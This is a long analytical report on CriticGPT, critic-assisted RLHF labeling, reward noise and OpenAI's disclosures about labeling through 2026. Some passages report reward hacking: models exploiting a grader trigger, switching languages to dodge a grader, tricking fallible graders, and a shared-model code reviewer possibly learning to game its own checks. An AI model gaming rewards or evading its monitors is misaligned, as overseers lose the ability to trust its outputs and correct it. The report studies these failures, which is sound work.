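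None of these experiments compared giving advice before a person's first judgment with giving it afterward. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* recommends showing the automated review only after the manual one. This order wouldn't save time, but it would preserve whatever the reviewer finds alone. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it.

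At least one company, the language-learning company Duolingo, already has annotators decide before anyone considers the model's answer, as Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) describe in *WhoSaidIt*. A senior expert then reviews a selection of the disagreements and keeps the annotator's label unless there is clear evidence against it. Gao and colleagues adopted this order partly because of the results from Schroeder and colleagues, but they didn't test it against the alternative.

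The experiments don't support simply preferring argued critiques to bare labels. People copied bare labels in the conversation study, while in the fact-checking study, reasoning made a wrong verdict more harmful. Giving labelers something they can test may be more useful than giving them a claim. For example, "Try `/safedir2/salaries.txt`" is closer to a search result than the verdict "This check is insecure", because the labeler can run the input and see what happens. A critic that gave labelers the input before its opinion might therefore mislead them less, though none of these studies tried this with code.

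The best form of advice may also change as labelers improve. For Jain and colleagues' practiced raters, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the model's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them significantly less accurate than getting no help. OpenAI's labelers did this kind of work regularly, so they may have been more like the practiced raters than the newcomers.

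## Whether catching more errors yields a better-trained model

McAleese and colleagues assumed that labelers who catch more bugs will produce a better model, but didn't test this. In the closest experiment since, labels from people who could use search engines and language models improved a reward model much more than labels the same people made without them. Whether the trained model also benefits probably depends more on whether the critic keeps adding the same mistake than on how many mistakes it adds.

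### The missing experiment

For CriticGPT to improve ChatGPT, critiques have to help labelers notice bugs, noticing bugs has to help them choose the better answer, and training on those choices has to produce a model that writes better code. The team experiment provides evidence that critiques help labelers notice bugs. The competition experiment tested whether labelers chose the better answer more often and found no significant gain. The paper has no data on a model trained on those choices.

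According to McAleese and colleagues, the ideal test would run RLHF with and without critiques for the labelers, then compare the code that the two final models write. Both runs would need to start from the same checkpoint and use the same amount of labeler time, since an unaided labeler could make more comparisons in the time it takes to read a critique. The researchers said they did not run this test because of the expense.

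"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" also gives a reason why catching more errors might not yield a better-trained model. Critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and if the new biases are consistent across labels, they could make RLHF less effective.

### Scattered mistakes and repeated ones

CriticGPT's comment about the encryption library shows how this could happen. Suppose ChatGPT writes two encryption functions. Answer A imports PyCryptodome under its normal name, `Crypto`. Answer B uses `Cryptodome`, which fails on a computer that has only the standard package. Labelers who make no mistakes would prefer A in 70% of comparisons.

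Now suppose labelers are careless and record the opposite of their real choice 20% of the time. A keeps 80% of its wins and gains 20% of B's, so it wins

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 62%

of the comparisons. Suppose instead that labelers are careful, but CriticGPT keeps telling them that `Cryptodome` is the "preferred" name. If this reverses 40% of A's wins and changes nothing else, A wins 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%.

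| Labels | A wins | A's lead in reward-model points |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 70% | 0.85 |
| 20% random flips | 62% | 0.49 |
| False alarm reverses 40% of A's wins | 42% | −0.32 |

With random flips, training still favors A, but it would take roughly three times as many comparisons to be equally sure that A is better. With the false alarm, training favors the import that fails, and collecting more labels only reinforces the error in the reward model.

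The false alarm also changes more labels in this example, 28% compared with 20%, but that isn't the main reason for the difference. Randomly flipping 28% of labels would still leave A winning 59% of the time. If the false alarm changed only 20% of them, all against A, it would reduce A's wins to 50% and erase the preference.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) finds that ranking answers in the right order is sufficient for a reward to improve a model through training. Randomly flipping preference labels at any rate below 50% preserves that order in this example, but the paper notes that real preference errors are often asymmetric.

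Developers who know the rate of random flips can also correct for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training method that does this, and gives 5% to 20% as the usual range. In the example, the correction recovers the true figure exactly: (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 70%. But if a developer mistook the false alarm for random noise, the same correction would give (0.42 − 0.2) / 0.6 ≈ 37%, which is further from the true figure than the uncorrected 42%. The true rate is also hard to establish. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in one popular human dataset are noisy, and notes that disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts.

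Some consistent errors are harmless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a systematic shift in the ratings barely changed a reward model's accuracy. A critic that made labelers equally harsh about all code would probably do little damage for the same reason. A consistent error becomes harmful when it depends on something the trained model can change, such as the name of an import.

### What wrong rewards did in training

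*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automated grading. These studies had no labelers in the training loop, but many trained a model on faulty rewards and measured the result.

Their findings mostly fit the calculation above. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions at random, and a small Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a set of math problems, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. In another, the grader wrongly accepted answers that contained the trigger "python". The model learned to produce the trigger, and its accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. However, a Llama model collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards for 30% of questions at random.

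The survey also contains the best argument for OpenAI's assumption. If errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, they multiply the training signal by

J = 1 − share of flawed answers accepted − share of correct answers rejected

Suppose unaided labelers accept 40% of flawed programs and reject 5% of correct ones, so J is 0.55. With a critic, they accept 20% of flawed programs and reject 15% of correct ones, so J is 0.65. The critic triples the rate of false alarms but still strengthens the signal. One of the studies also found that, at the same J, accepting flawed code did more harm than rejecting correct code. A critic that reduces missed bugs but causes more false alarms could therefore be worth using.

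But the formula doesn't cover a false alarm that recurs whenever code has a particular feature. Models learn to work around such errors. Gupta and Joshi mention a case in which the grader rejected answers in English, and the model started answering in Chinese.

Catching more errors doesn't always improve the trained model much. One grader was far more accurate than a standard math checker, but training with it improved the resulting model by only 0.8 points. In a study of programming tasks, weak tests raised the model's training reward by about 8 points without affecting its accuracy on new problems. The tests had accepted some bad code, but the model hadn't learned to write more of it. Labelers who caught such errors would improve the labels but might hardly change the model.

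### Labels made with and without machine help

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) came closest to running the missing experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They had the same annotators label three similar batches of answer pairs with different amounts of help, then added each batch to the same reward model's training data.

| What annotators had | Reward model's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| (before the new labels) | 71.0 | – |
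| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a model's notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before this test, the researchers trained reward models on the three batches and found differences of up to 0.6 points. The notes added only 0.7 points, so they have no clear benefit. The 2.8-point advantage of the full procedure over unaided labeling is much harder to explain by differences between the batches.

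This supports OpenAI's assumption, because a person made the final decision in every case. However, these annotators didn't start from a critique. They had to check facts with a search engine and check code by having a language model run it. Both steps bring in information from outside the model, unlike a critique that merely asserts a bug. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of search from that of the language models.

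The scores may favor assisted labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the benchmarks' answer keys came from models or automatic methods. Schroeder and colleagues found that people's labels tend to move toward a model's suggestions, so annotators who consult language models may agree more with a key produced partly by language models, even if their labels are no more accurate.

The comparison also didn't test models trained with the reward models. Liu and colleagues did use their finished reward models to train other models. A Llama model's average score rose from 33.2 to 40.9, compared with 34.4 when they used the better of two older reward models. With the other older reward model, the score fell to 31.6, so training with a poor reward model can make a model worse. But the new reward models had learned from 26 million answer pairs, and people had checked fewer than 500,000 of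 them. The result is evidence that training with better reward models produces better models, but not that help for labelers caused the improvement.

The same project compared human and AI feedback. The reward model gained 0.1 points when language models filtered the data alone and 2.3 points when people filtered it with access to the same kinds of tools. After eight rounds of data collection, the version with human guidance scored 79.0, and the version without it scored 74.2. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the gap may now be smaller.

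Apparent gains from AI feedback can also arise because the model giving feedback is stronger than the one that wrote the example answers. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) studied models trained first to imitate GPT-3.5's answers and then on GPT-4's preferences. The second stage seemed to help a lot, but training only to imitate GPT-4's answers worked at least as well as both stages together. They had no human labelers and warned against applying the result to RLHF. Still, any future test of whether model-written critiques yield a better-trained model should also check whether a model strong enough to help labelers would improve training more by writing example answers.

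### Reward models that write critiques

Some reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing one. People usually train them on the final choice alone. With only two options, a model can often choose correctly for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with flawed critiques, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

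They trained a reward model to choose correctly and gave it a bonus if the main points of its critique matched those in a human critique. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used a stricter version, in which a correct choice earned little reward unless the reasons also matched. Both teams then used their reward models to train a language model, and compared it with one trained with a reward model that had learned only from the choices.

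| Result for the trained model | Reward model learned from choices | Reward model also learned from human critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| Creative writing (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 62.0% | 69.1% |
| Wins when compared directly (Wang, Wang and colleagues) | 39.4% | 52.3% |

The improvement in creative writing is well outside the margin of error, but the one on hard prompts isn't. In the direct comparison, the lead ranged from about 6 to 23 points, depending on which model did the judging.

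Wang, Wang and colleagues also tested their reward models on code, using automated tests, not human judgment, to check the results. Each reward model picked the program it rated highest out of eight. Without selection, a single program passed 77% of the time. The reward model trained only on choices did slightly worse, at 75%, while the one also trained on human critiques reached 86%. This measures selection, not training, but a reward model that can't pick the better program is unlikely to train a model to write one.

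People wrote the reference critiques in advance, and nobody reviewed the reward models' critiques during training. So these studies don't test whether critiques help labelers. They do suggest that a company could benefit from training its reward model on the labelers' written comments as well as their ratings.

Critic-assisted comments might be less useful for this purpose. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' tests, even the best models gave only about 40% of the reasons that people gave. If labelers keep many of a critic's comments and add few of their own, as they did with CriticGPT, their critiques will contain fewer of the reasons that models miss.

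### Critics trained on whether the answer improves

CriticGPT learned from labelers' opinions of its critiques. A critic can instead earn a reward when a model uses its critique to write a good revision. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this method to code and scores each revision by running the program, so it needs no human critiques.

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) reports that the critiques people prefer don't necessarily lead to better revisions. This is a reason to be cautious about CriticGPT's win rates, which also measure preference.

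However, a labeler and a model that revises code need different things from a critique. If a model adopted the fix that CriticGPT suggested for the "/safedir" function, the revised code would still fail a test that used a symbolic link. The critique might then receive no reward, even though it had identified both problems for the labeler.

Rewarding a critic for better revisions can also distort its critiques. In *Critique-RL* (2025), some critics became too conservative and encouraged the model to keep its answers, while others became too aggressive and risked turning correct answers into wrong ones. With a labeler, the conservative critic would leave bugs unreported and the aggressive one would raise false alarms. Even when revisions improve, the critique may not be the cause, as *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) points out. The model might have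 improved its answer on a second attempt anyway.

*CriticSearch* (2025) is more relevant to the missing experiment because it changes the critic and measures the resulting model. The researchers trained the same search agent with a small critic and with a larger one, and the larger critic led to a higher average score across four sets of questions. People scored only 20 sample runs, to check the critics' accuracy. The better critic led to a better model, but its scores went straight into training. Labelers reviewing a critic's comments could reduce the benefit by rejecting correct ones or increase it by removing false ones.

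### Errors that the critic shares with the model

CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, so they probably share some misconceptions. Labelers using CriticGPT could therefore catch more bugs in total while becoming worse at catching the bugs that come from those misconceptions.

Suppose ChatGPT makes careless slips and errors based on misconceptions equally often. Labelers compare a flawed answer with a correct one. If they notice the flaw, they choose the correct answer. If they don't, they choose it only 40% of the time, because the flawed answer looks more polished. When labelers catch a share c of the flaws, the correct answer wins c + 0.4 × (1 − c) of the comparisons. With invented catch rates, this gives:

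| Type of error | Caught without critic | Correct answer wins | Caught with critic | Correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless slips | 30% | 58% | 80% | 88% |
| Misconceptions | 30% | 58% | 10% | 46% |
| Both together | 30% | 58% | 45% | 67% |

The critic helps labelers catch 50% more bugs, and the labels are more accurate overall. But training now favors answers with misconceptions, which it didn't before. Counting only the total number of bugs caught would not reveal this.

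In this example, the labels get worse because labelers search less once they have a critique, as the code reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review seem to have done. If the labelers searched as carefully as before, they would still catch 30% of the misconceptions, and the critic would only help. A shared blind spot therefore limits what a critic can contribute, but it makes the labels worse only if people rely on the critic to find everything.

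Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on the effect of such errors in math training, again without labelers. Researchers replaced some of the correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. Accuracy fell gradually, by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced them all. But a method for correcting label noise failed even when the researchers gave it the true error rates, and only checking the labels again worked.

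Shared errors may matter more as models improve. In another study from the survey, a model that checked answers without a reference rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Adding more critics may not help much, since nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

To look for errors that both the critic and the labelers using it miss, a company could withhold critiques from a random sample of its labelers. If those labelers kept reporting a type of error that the assisted ones rarely mentioned, the critic would probably be missing it, and the assisted labelers would be trusting the critic too much.

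## What is known about critics in OpenAI's labeling since 2024

OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it was starting to build critics into its labeling process, but it doesn't appear to have confirmed since then that labelers use them in production. In December 2025, its researchers described automated checks that work without a labeler and help train models to write code. Contractors' accounts from September 2026 suggest that some labeling projects are unlikely to use drafts like CriticGPT's, though the accounts contain little about code.

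### What would count as confirmation

A company can confirm its use of critics in labeling at several levels. The examples here are invented:

| Level | What the company discloses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | a plan | "We will show critiques to labelers." |
| Statement of use | the fact that it uses critics | "Our labelers work with critiques." |
| Description of use | the tasks, the number of labelers and what they see | "Labelers see a critique on every Python task." |
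| Measured results | the effect on regular labeling | "Labelers who saw critiques caught 15% more planted bugs." |

OpenAI could truthfully say that it uses critics in labeling even if only ten labelers had tried them in a trial, so such a statement isn't very informative without details of how widely they are used. Even wide use isn't evidence that critics improve labels, because a company might keep using one to save time without checking label quality.

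In 2024, OpenAI had a working version of assisted labeling, the pre-filled form from the team experiments, and had tested it with the people who would have used it in a wider rollout. But the labelers wrote these critiques for a study, so the CriticGPT experiments didn't measure regular labeling. McAleese and colleagues don't report that OpenAI had adopted the form for its everyday comparisons.

### The June 2024 plan

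In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT‑like models into our RLHF labeling pipeline" and "planning to scale this work further and put it into practice". This suggests that some preparation had started, but that labelers were probably not yet using the models routinely. OpenAI gave no date, number of labelers or list of tasks, and it reported no completed rollout.

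The phrase "CriticGPT‑like models" is broad enough to include a successor, so OpenAI could have abandoned CriticGPT itself and still carried out the plan. But OpenAI also promised trainers "explicit AI assistance", which means they would see the help. OpenAI could sensibly run a critic over finished labels and send the doubtful ones to another labeler, but if no one saw a critique, this wouldn't be the assistance it announced.

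The announcement also describes a limitation that might have forced OpenAI to change the plan. OpenAI had trained CriticGPT on quite short answers, and wrote that supervising future agents would require ways to help trainers understand long and complex tasks. A coding agent may edit a dozen files, run tests and revise its work. A critic that reads one block of Python would check only a small part of that work.

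Staff changes may also have contributed. The CriticGPT paper credits the work to OpenAI's "superalignment scalable oversight team", but Leike had left the company before publication, and Trębacz later moved to work on the code reviewer. None of this is good evidence that OpenAI dropped the plan, since projects often continue after the people who started them move on.

### "Wasn't suitable for deployment in practice"

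Trębacz and colleagues wrote in their December 2025 post about the code reviewer that the earlier CriticGPT research had shaped their methods, but "was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

Out of context, this sounds like an admission that the labeling plan had failed. Trębacz had run the CriticGPT team experiments and was probably in a position to know. But the passage is about reviewing code for developers. The next sentence lists what the new reviewer adds, and most of these improvements matter less to a labeler. The last column below is an inference from how labelers worked in the CriticGPT study:

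| What the newer reviewer adds | Why it helps developers | Would labelers in 2024 have needed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Context from the whole project | a change can break code in another file | rarely, because they judged short answers |
| Tools, including the ability to run code | the reviewer can test a suspected bug before reporting it | it would help, but labelers could run the code themselves |
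| A target for speed | developers are waiting to finish their change | no, because OpenAI could prepare critiques in advance |
| A target for precision | developers stop using a tool that wastes their time | partly, because checking comments is their job but false ones can still mislead them |
| Reasoning | the reviewer can work through less obvious problems | yes, for difficult bugs |

A critic could therefore be unsuitable for developers and still be useful to labelers.

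However, the wording is broad. If CriticGPT had been helping OpenAI's labelers for a year, one of its authors would probably have hesitated to call it unsuitable for deployment without mentioning that exception. The post also describes deployment elsewhere in detail. It says that OpenAI's code reviewer automatically checks every proposed code change inside the company, and it gives measured results. The statement is therefore modest evidence that the original CriticGPT never became a regular labeling tool, but much weaker evidence about a successor.

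Labelers' needs may also have moved closer to developers' needs by then. A labeler comparing two coding agents' changes to a large project would need a critic that can look at the project. CriticGPT would be a poor choice for this, though it might have worked well enough for the answers labelers judged in 2024.

### Automated checks during training

Trębacz and colleagues also wrote that OpenAI relies on automated checks when it trains models to generate code, and accepts false alarms in order to catch more mistakes. On the scale above, this is a statement of use for automated graders. The post doesn't include the number of training runs that use these checks or the share of the reward that comes from them.

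The checks can also use information about a task that a reviewer wouldn't have. For example, a training task might ask for the "/safedir" function and include a hidden note that the function must refuse symbolic links. The grader then only has to check whether the function follows them. A reviewer who sees the function in someone's project has to guess whether the programmer cares. If nobody else can create links in that directory, a warning about them may be a false alarm.

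This hidden note gives a grader much the same advantage that CriticGPT's labelers got from knowing about an inserted bug. A grader that does well with the note might also be a poor reviewer without it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single verifier used for both jobs could fail at both. They train the human-facing reviewer as a separate task.

The two jobs still overlap. The researchers monitor how well the reviewer grades code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Because the reviewer and Codex share the same underlying model, the researchers watch for signs that the model is learning to game or avoid its own checks. They acknowledge that there is no clean way to measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer usefully identifies problems in Codex's code and in people's code. A blind spot that affected both kinds of review equally wouldn't show up in that comparison.

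The post covers graders that work without people and reviewers that advise developers. It doesn't discuss critics that advise labelers, a noticeable omission given that it cites CriticGPT as an influence. It also doesn't establish that the training checks are CriticGPT's successors, since a check could be a test suite or a model that outputs a score without writing a critique. The statement that CriticGPT "shaped our methods" is too vague to show which methods the researchers meant.

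### System cards and training-data disclosures

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model that describes the model's safety tests and, more briefly, its training. If critics had become a standard part of labeling, the system card would be a natural place to mention them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists among the training data "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published in December 2025 for GPT-5.2, repeats this phrase. The earlier card for o3 and o4-mini, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, also includes it. The Stanford assessors scored OpenAI 0 on disclosing how it acquires data.

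The phrase could cover ratings, critiques or answers that people write from scratch, and it would be true whether or not a critic helped them. OpenAI seems to be reusing a standard sentence, so its appearance in three cards doesn't count as three independent pieces of evidence.

Later documents contain slightly different information:

| Document | Contributions from people | Contributions from models |
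|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 card, August 2025 | data from "human trainers and researchers" | model graders in many safety tests |
| GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 | none listed in the training section | changes to grading during reinforcement learning, with no details about the graders |
| EU training-data summary for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | data created by OpenAI, vendors and experienced professionals | synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialized models |

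OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that people still created training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated one day later, no longer mentions human trainers. They were probably left out because the card is shorter, with only two short paragraphs and a note about comparisons in its training section, and not because automated grading had replaced them.

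The EU form covers where training data came from, not how people labeled it or what they saw on screen, so critic-assisted labels might not appear there as a separate category. If a labeler used a critique to choose between two answers, OpenAI could report the result as human data. OpenAI might use the critique itself only to train a reward model. OpenAI discloses that specialized internal models generate examples for coding, safety and evaluation. A critic could be one of these models, but OpenAI says their purpose is to fill gaps where training data is scarce.

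One result in the GPT-5 system card helps explain why OpenAI might prefer an automated grader to an unaided person. OpenAI used a model with web access to find factual errors in ChatGPT's answers, then had people independently judge the same claims. The people agreed with the model 75% of the time. After examining the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the model tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did.

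When two judges disagree about whether a claim is true, exactly one of them is wrong, so with 25% disagreement their error rates add up to at least 25%. If the model was right in 60% of the disagreements (an invented figure), people were wrong about at least 15% of the claims and the model about at least 10%. Both rates would be higher if people and the model sometimes made the same mistake.

This test evaluated a grader for finished models, not a labeling process. OpenAI could have used the result as a reason either to show people the model's findings or to leave people out. The card describes no group that saw the model's findings, so it provides no evidence about the combination of people and model that CriticGPT was meant to create.

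The same card contains a clearer example of scoring during training. To make GPT-5 less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree with users), OpenAI scored its responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. The card doesn't specify whether people or a model assigned the scores. A model seems likely if there were many conversations to score, but OpenAI could also have had people label a smaller set and trained a classifier on their labels. OpenAI also acknowledges that models can learn to trick fallible graders, so automated grading can still reward convincing but wrong answers.

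In a March post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote that reward models learn from millions of human preference judgments. They warned that the models can pick up "labeling artifacts", such as a preference for a superficial style. Their method, ARGO, converts a reward model into a readable list of criteria, which could help researchers notice such a preference. A critic that influenced thousands of labelers could create such artifacts, but they don't mention critics when explaining the problem.

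The lack of any mention of critics in the cards' training sections is weak evidence because those sections hardly describe labeling at all. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI's labelers use critics. If OpenAI would mention this in a card only 5% of the time, finding no mention lowers the estimate to

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 49%

The December 2025 post deserves more weight because it discusses CriticGPT and what came after it. If critics had been used successfully in labeling and there were a 40% chance that the post would mention it, the omission would lower a 50% estimate of such use to about 38%. These probabilities are guesses, but even with generous ones, the omissions wouldn't prove that OpenAI dropped the plan.

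### Reports of a "universal verifier"

The Decoder's 2025 article *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* describes a "universal verifier", a more ambitious grader that automatically rates answers, even for subjective tasks such as creative writing. The article, which draws heavily on reporting by The Information, also reports that OpenAI used the verifier for the model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

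If this is accurate, OpenAI had started to automate judgments for which there is no simple test, such as whether a short story is good. Labelers had been useful for these judgments, so a model that could make them reliably would reduce the need for labelers and for critics to help them.

The report is secondhand, and it doesn't explain how the verifier reaches its ratings or how often it is wrong. "Universal" could describe the range of tasks OpenAI hopes the verifier will cover rather than the range on which it works well. The report also doesn't link the verifier to CriticGPT. The verifier might write a critique before choosing a score, or it might produce only the score. As evidence about labeling, the report shows at most that OpenAI has used automated grading.

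The article also reports that o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, improved during training by comparing its answers to expert-level questions with human solutions. Experts who write solutions don't need a critic to compare two model answers for them. OpenAI also disclosed in 2026 that experienced professionals created examples of real-world work. Together, these reports suggest that some human effort may have moved from judging answers to providing the material that graders use.

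But it hadn't all moved by September 2026, when contractors were still rating ChatGPT's responses.

### What contractors describe

The most detailed recent account of this work comes from the news site 404 Media. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that hundreds of contractors were reviewing real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. Cox had seen instruction guides, Slack channels, prompts and the rating system. Contractors choose a task from a dashboard and then work in three steps:

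1. They read the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation.
2. They summarize what they think the user wants.
3. They rate and critique a set of responses from ChatGPT.

People write the critiques in the last step, and no step involves reading or editing a model's critique. The instructions call for responses that show an understanding of the user's intent and are clear and suitably warm. Contractors also help make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human.

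Labelers can't test the warmth of a reply as they can test for the "/safedir" bug, and people readily adopt a model's suggestions on such tasks, as the workers who labeled conversations about vaccination did. OpenAI would therefore have good reason to keep a critic out of this project even if it used one for code. For example, if a critic trained on earlier ratings praised flattering replies, it could encourage contractors to approve the behavior OpenAI was trying to reduce.

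A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported on other OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand contractors. One leaked document bars reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work, from using AI "to review, write feedback, or write comments". The ban also covers AI translation and the writing assistant Grammarly.

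All three contractors Cox interviewed about OpenAI's projects confirmed that reviewers aren't supposed to use AI, and two knew of people who had lost their work for doing so. One admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

Mercor, which hires contractors for AI training and had employed two of Cox's sources, confirmed that it has such a ban. A spokesperson told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects" and that it immediately removes people from a project after confirming a violation. This is better evidence than the anonymous accounts alone, but it applies only to contractors who work through Mercor.

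OpenAI's comments to Cox about Project Lily concerned privacy. The company said it runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter model before contractors see them, and acknowledged that some sensitive details can still get through. OpenAI therefore uses AI in this labeling process, but its comments don't establish whether it also uses critics.

### Why a ban on AI leaves room for a critic

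OpenAI could forbid labelers to use their own AI tools and still show them model-written critiques. Contractors in Project Lily already read text that an OpenAI model may have altered to remove personal information, and their dashboard sometimes shows a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. OpenAI could add a critique to the same page.

A critic supplied by OpenAI would also have advantages over a chatbot that a contractor uses privately. OpenAI would know which model wrote each comment. It could save the original draft, see what the labeler changed, and withhold critiques from some labelers to measure their effect. If a contractor secretly copies an answer from a chatbot, OpenAI may record the chatbot's opinion as independent human judgment, and might not know that it came from a competitor's model.

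Still, the leaked rules make it hard to imagine that these projects use the version of the 2024 plan in which labelers start from model-written comments. In the CriticGPT experiments, labelers started with a form full of such comments and often kept some unchanged. But reviewers on the 2026 projects look for signs of AI writing, such as repetitive wording and overuse of dashes, and for work finished very quickly. If OpenAI supplied draft comments, honest contractors would routinely submit AI writing and might well finish faster.

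Reviewers could still catch cheating if the system marked which text came from OpenAI's critic, but the rules Cox quotes contain no exception for marked text. They tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern and to avoid AI detection software because it is unreliable. Those instructions make much more sense if every comment should come from a person.

Other uses of critics would be easier to combine with the ban because they wouldn't fill the form with AI text. A critique could appear beside the form while the labeler still writes all the comments, or a critic could examine finished ratings and select some for a second look. The accounts are therefore stronger evidence against the use of pre-filled drafts in these projects than against the use of critics in general, and they are very weak evidence about specialist projects where programmers review code.

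The dismissals also reveal a problem for any company that wants to measure a critic's benefit. Some supposedly unaided labelers may already be using AI. Suppose people working alone catch 50% of bugs and people with a critic catch 70%. If 20% of the "unaided" group secretly use a tool that is just as good, that group will catch

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%

of the bugs. The critic will then appear to add 16 percentage points instead of 20. The hidden use could also go the other way and make labels worse, if people copied a chatbot's mistakes without checking them.

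Some bad labels have causes other than trying to save time. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox of choosing responses at random or deliberately choosing the worst ones. A critique wouldn't help someone who ignores the answers, but a company could compare a labeler's choices with a critic's findings and investigate repeated disagreements about errors that were easy to confirm. The company would need to be careful, because a labeler who correctly rejects the critic's mistakes would also disagree with it.

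### Used, dropped or automated?

The lack of confirmation since 2024 has three plausible explanations. OpenAI may use critics in labeling without disclosing it, it may have dropped the plan, or it may have turned its work on critics into automated grading. These aren't mutually exclusive, since OpenAI could have dropped critics for chat labeling, kept them for a few specialist projects, and automated most checks on code.

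| Evidence | If critics are in undisclosed use | If OpenAI dropped the plan | If critics became automated graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment" | a newer model has probably replaced it | fits well | fits well |
| Automated checks in code training | labelers could still use critics elsewhere | may explain why labelers no longer needed them | fits well, but the link to CriticGPT is uncertain |
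| Contractors' accounts and the AI ban | critics are probably in other projects or outside the labeling form | fits well | fits if people mainly judge what graders can't |
| No mention in system cards' training sections | fits, because the cards hardly describe labeling | fits | fits |

Undisclosed use is hard to rule out. OpenAI had the labelers, the form and a working critic in 2024, and it has published little about its labeling since then. Contractors aren't free to discuss their work, so Cox gave them anonymity. If a small team of programmers at OpenAI were working with critiques, outsiders might never hear about it. Widespread use would be harder to hide, because thousands of people would have seen the critiques.

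OpenAI may well have dropped its plan to use the original CriticGPT in labeling. The model was trained on short answers, invented some bugs, and hadn't produced a significant gain when labelers had to choose between programs. OpenAI would have had to pay labelers to read its critiques without knowing whether the model trained on their labels would improve. But there is no statement that OpenAI canceled the plan, and the 2025 description of CriticGPT as unsuitable doesn't clearly apply to labeling.

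The shift to automated grading has the strongest direct evidence, at least for code. OpenAI researchers confirm that automated checks help train code-writing models, and they trace some of their methods to CriticGPT. An automated grader can also score every attempt during training, including those labelers would not have time to read. It is unclear whether OpenAI redirected its critic research to build these graders or developed them separately.

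The evidence suggests that OpenAI probably never made CriticGPT itself a standard tool for its labelers, and that automated graders took over at least some of the work it might have helped with. But there is far too little evidence to conclude that no labeler at OpenAI uses a critic. OpenAI could settle most of this by disclosing whether labelers see model-written critiques, on which tasks, and how often they accept them.

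### Other developers

The closest published example from another developer is Skywork-Reward-V2. It reaches the highest level of confirmation for machine-assisted labeling, but its annotators didn't start from a critique. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models, but this doesn't establish whether its reviewers see critiques. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues had found no documented production use at any leading lab, which suggests that OpenAI isn't unusual in leaving this question open.

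## What deployed AI code review shows

OpenAI's best-documented deployed critic is the code reviewer in Codex, whose comments go to programmers rather than labelers. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) a day, and OpenAI reported that programmers changed their code after about half of its comments. This suggests that programmers find many of the comments useful, but it is weak evidence about the bugs the reviewer misses. In independent tests from 2026, AI reviewers missed many of the harder bugs.

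### What the reviewer adds to CriticGPT

CriticGPT read one block of Python and wrote a critique of it. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, which launched a new code reviewer in September 2025, describes a tool closer to an agent. The reviewer searches the whole project, runs code, and compares the programmer's stated purpose for a change with what the change does. It posts its comments on the pull request, where the programmer can ask Codex to make the fix.

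In an earlier example, one file stored a time in seconds and another read it as milliseconds. This reviewer could find both files, run the code, and see the program wait for only a thousandth of the intended time.

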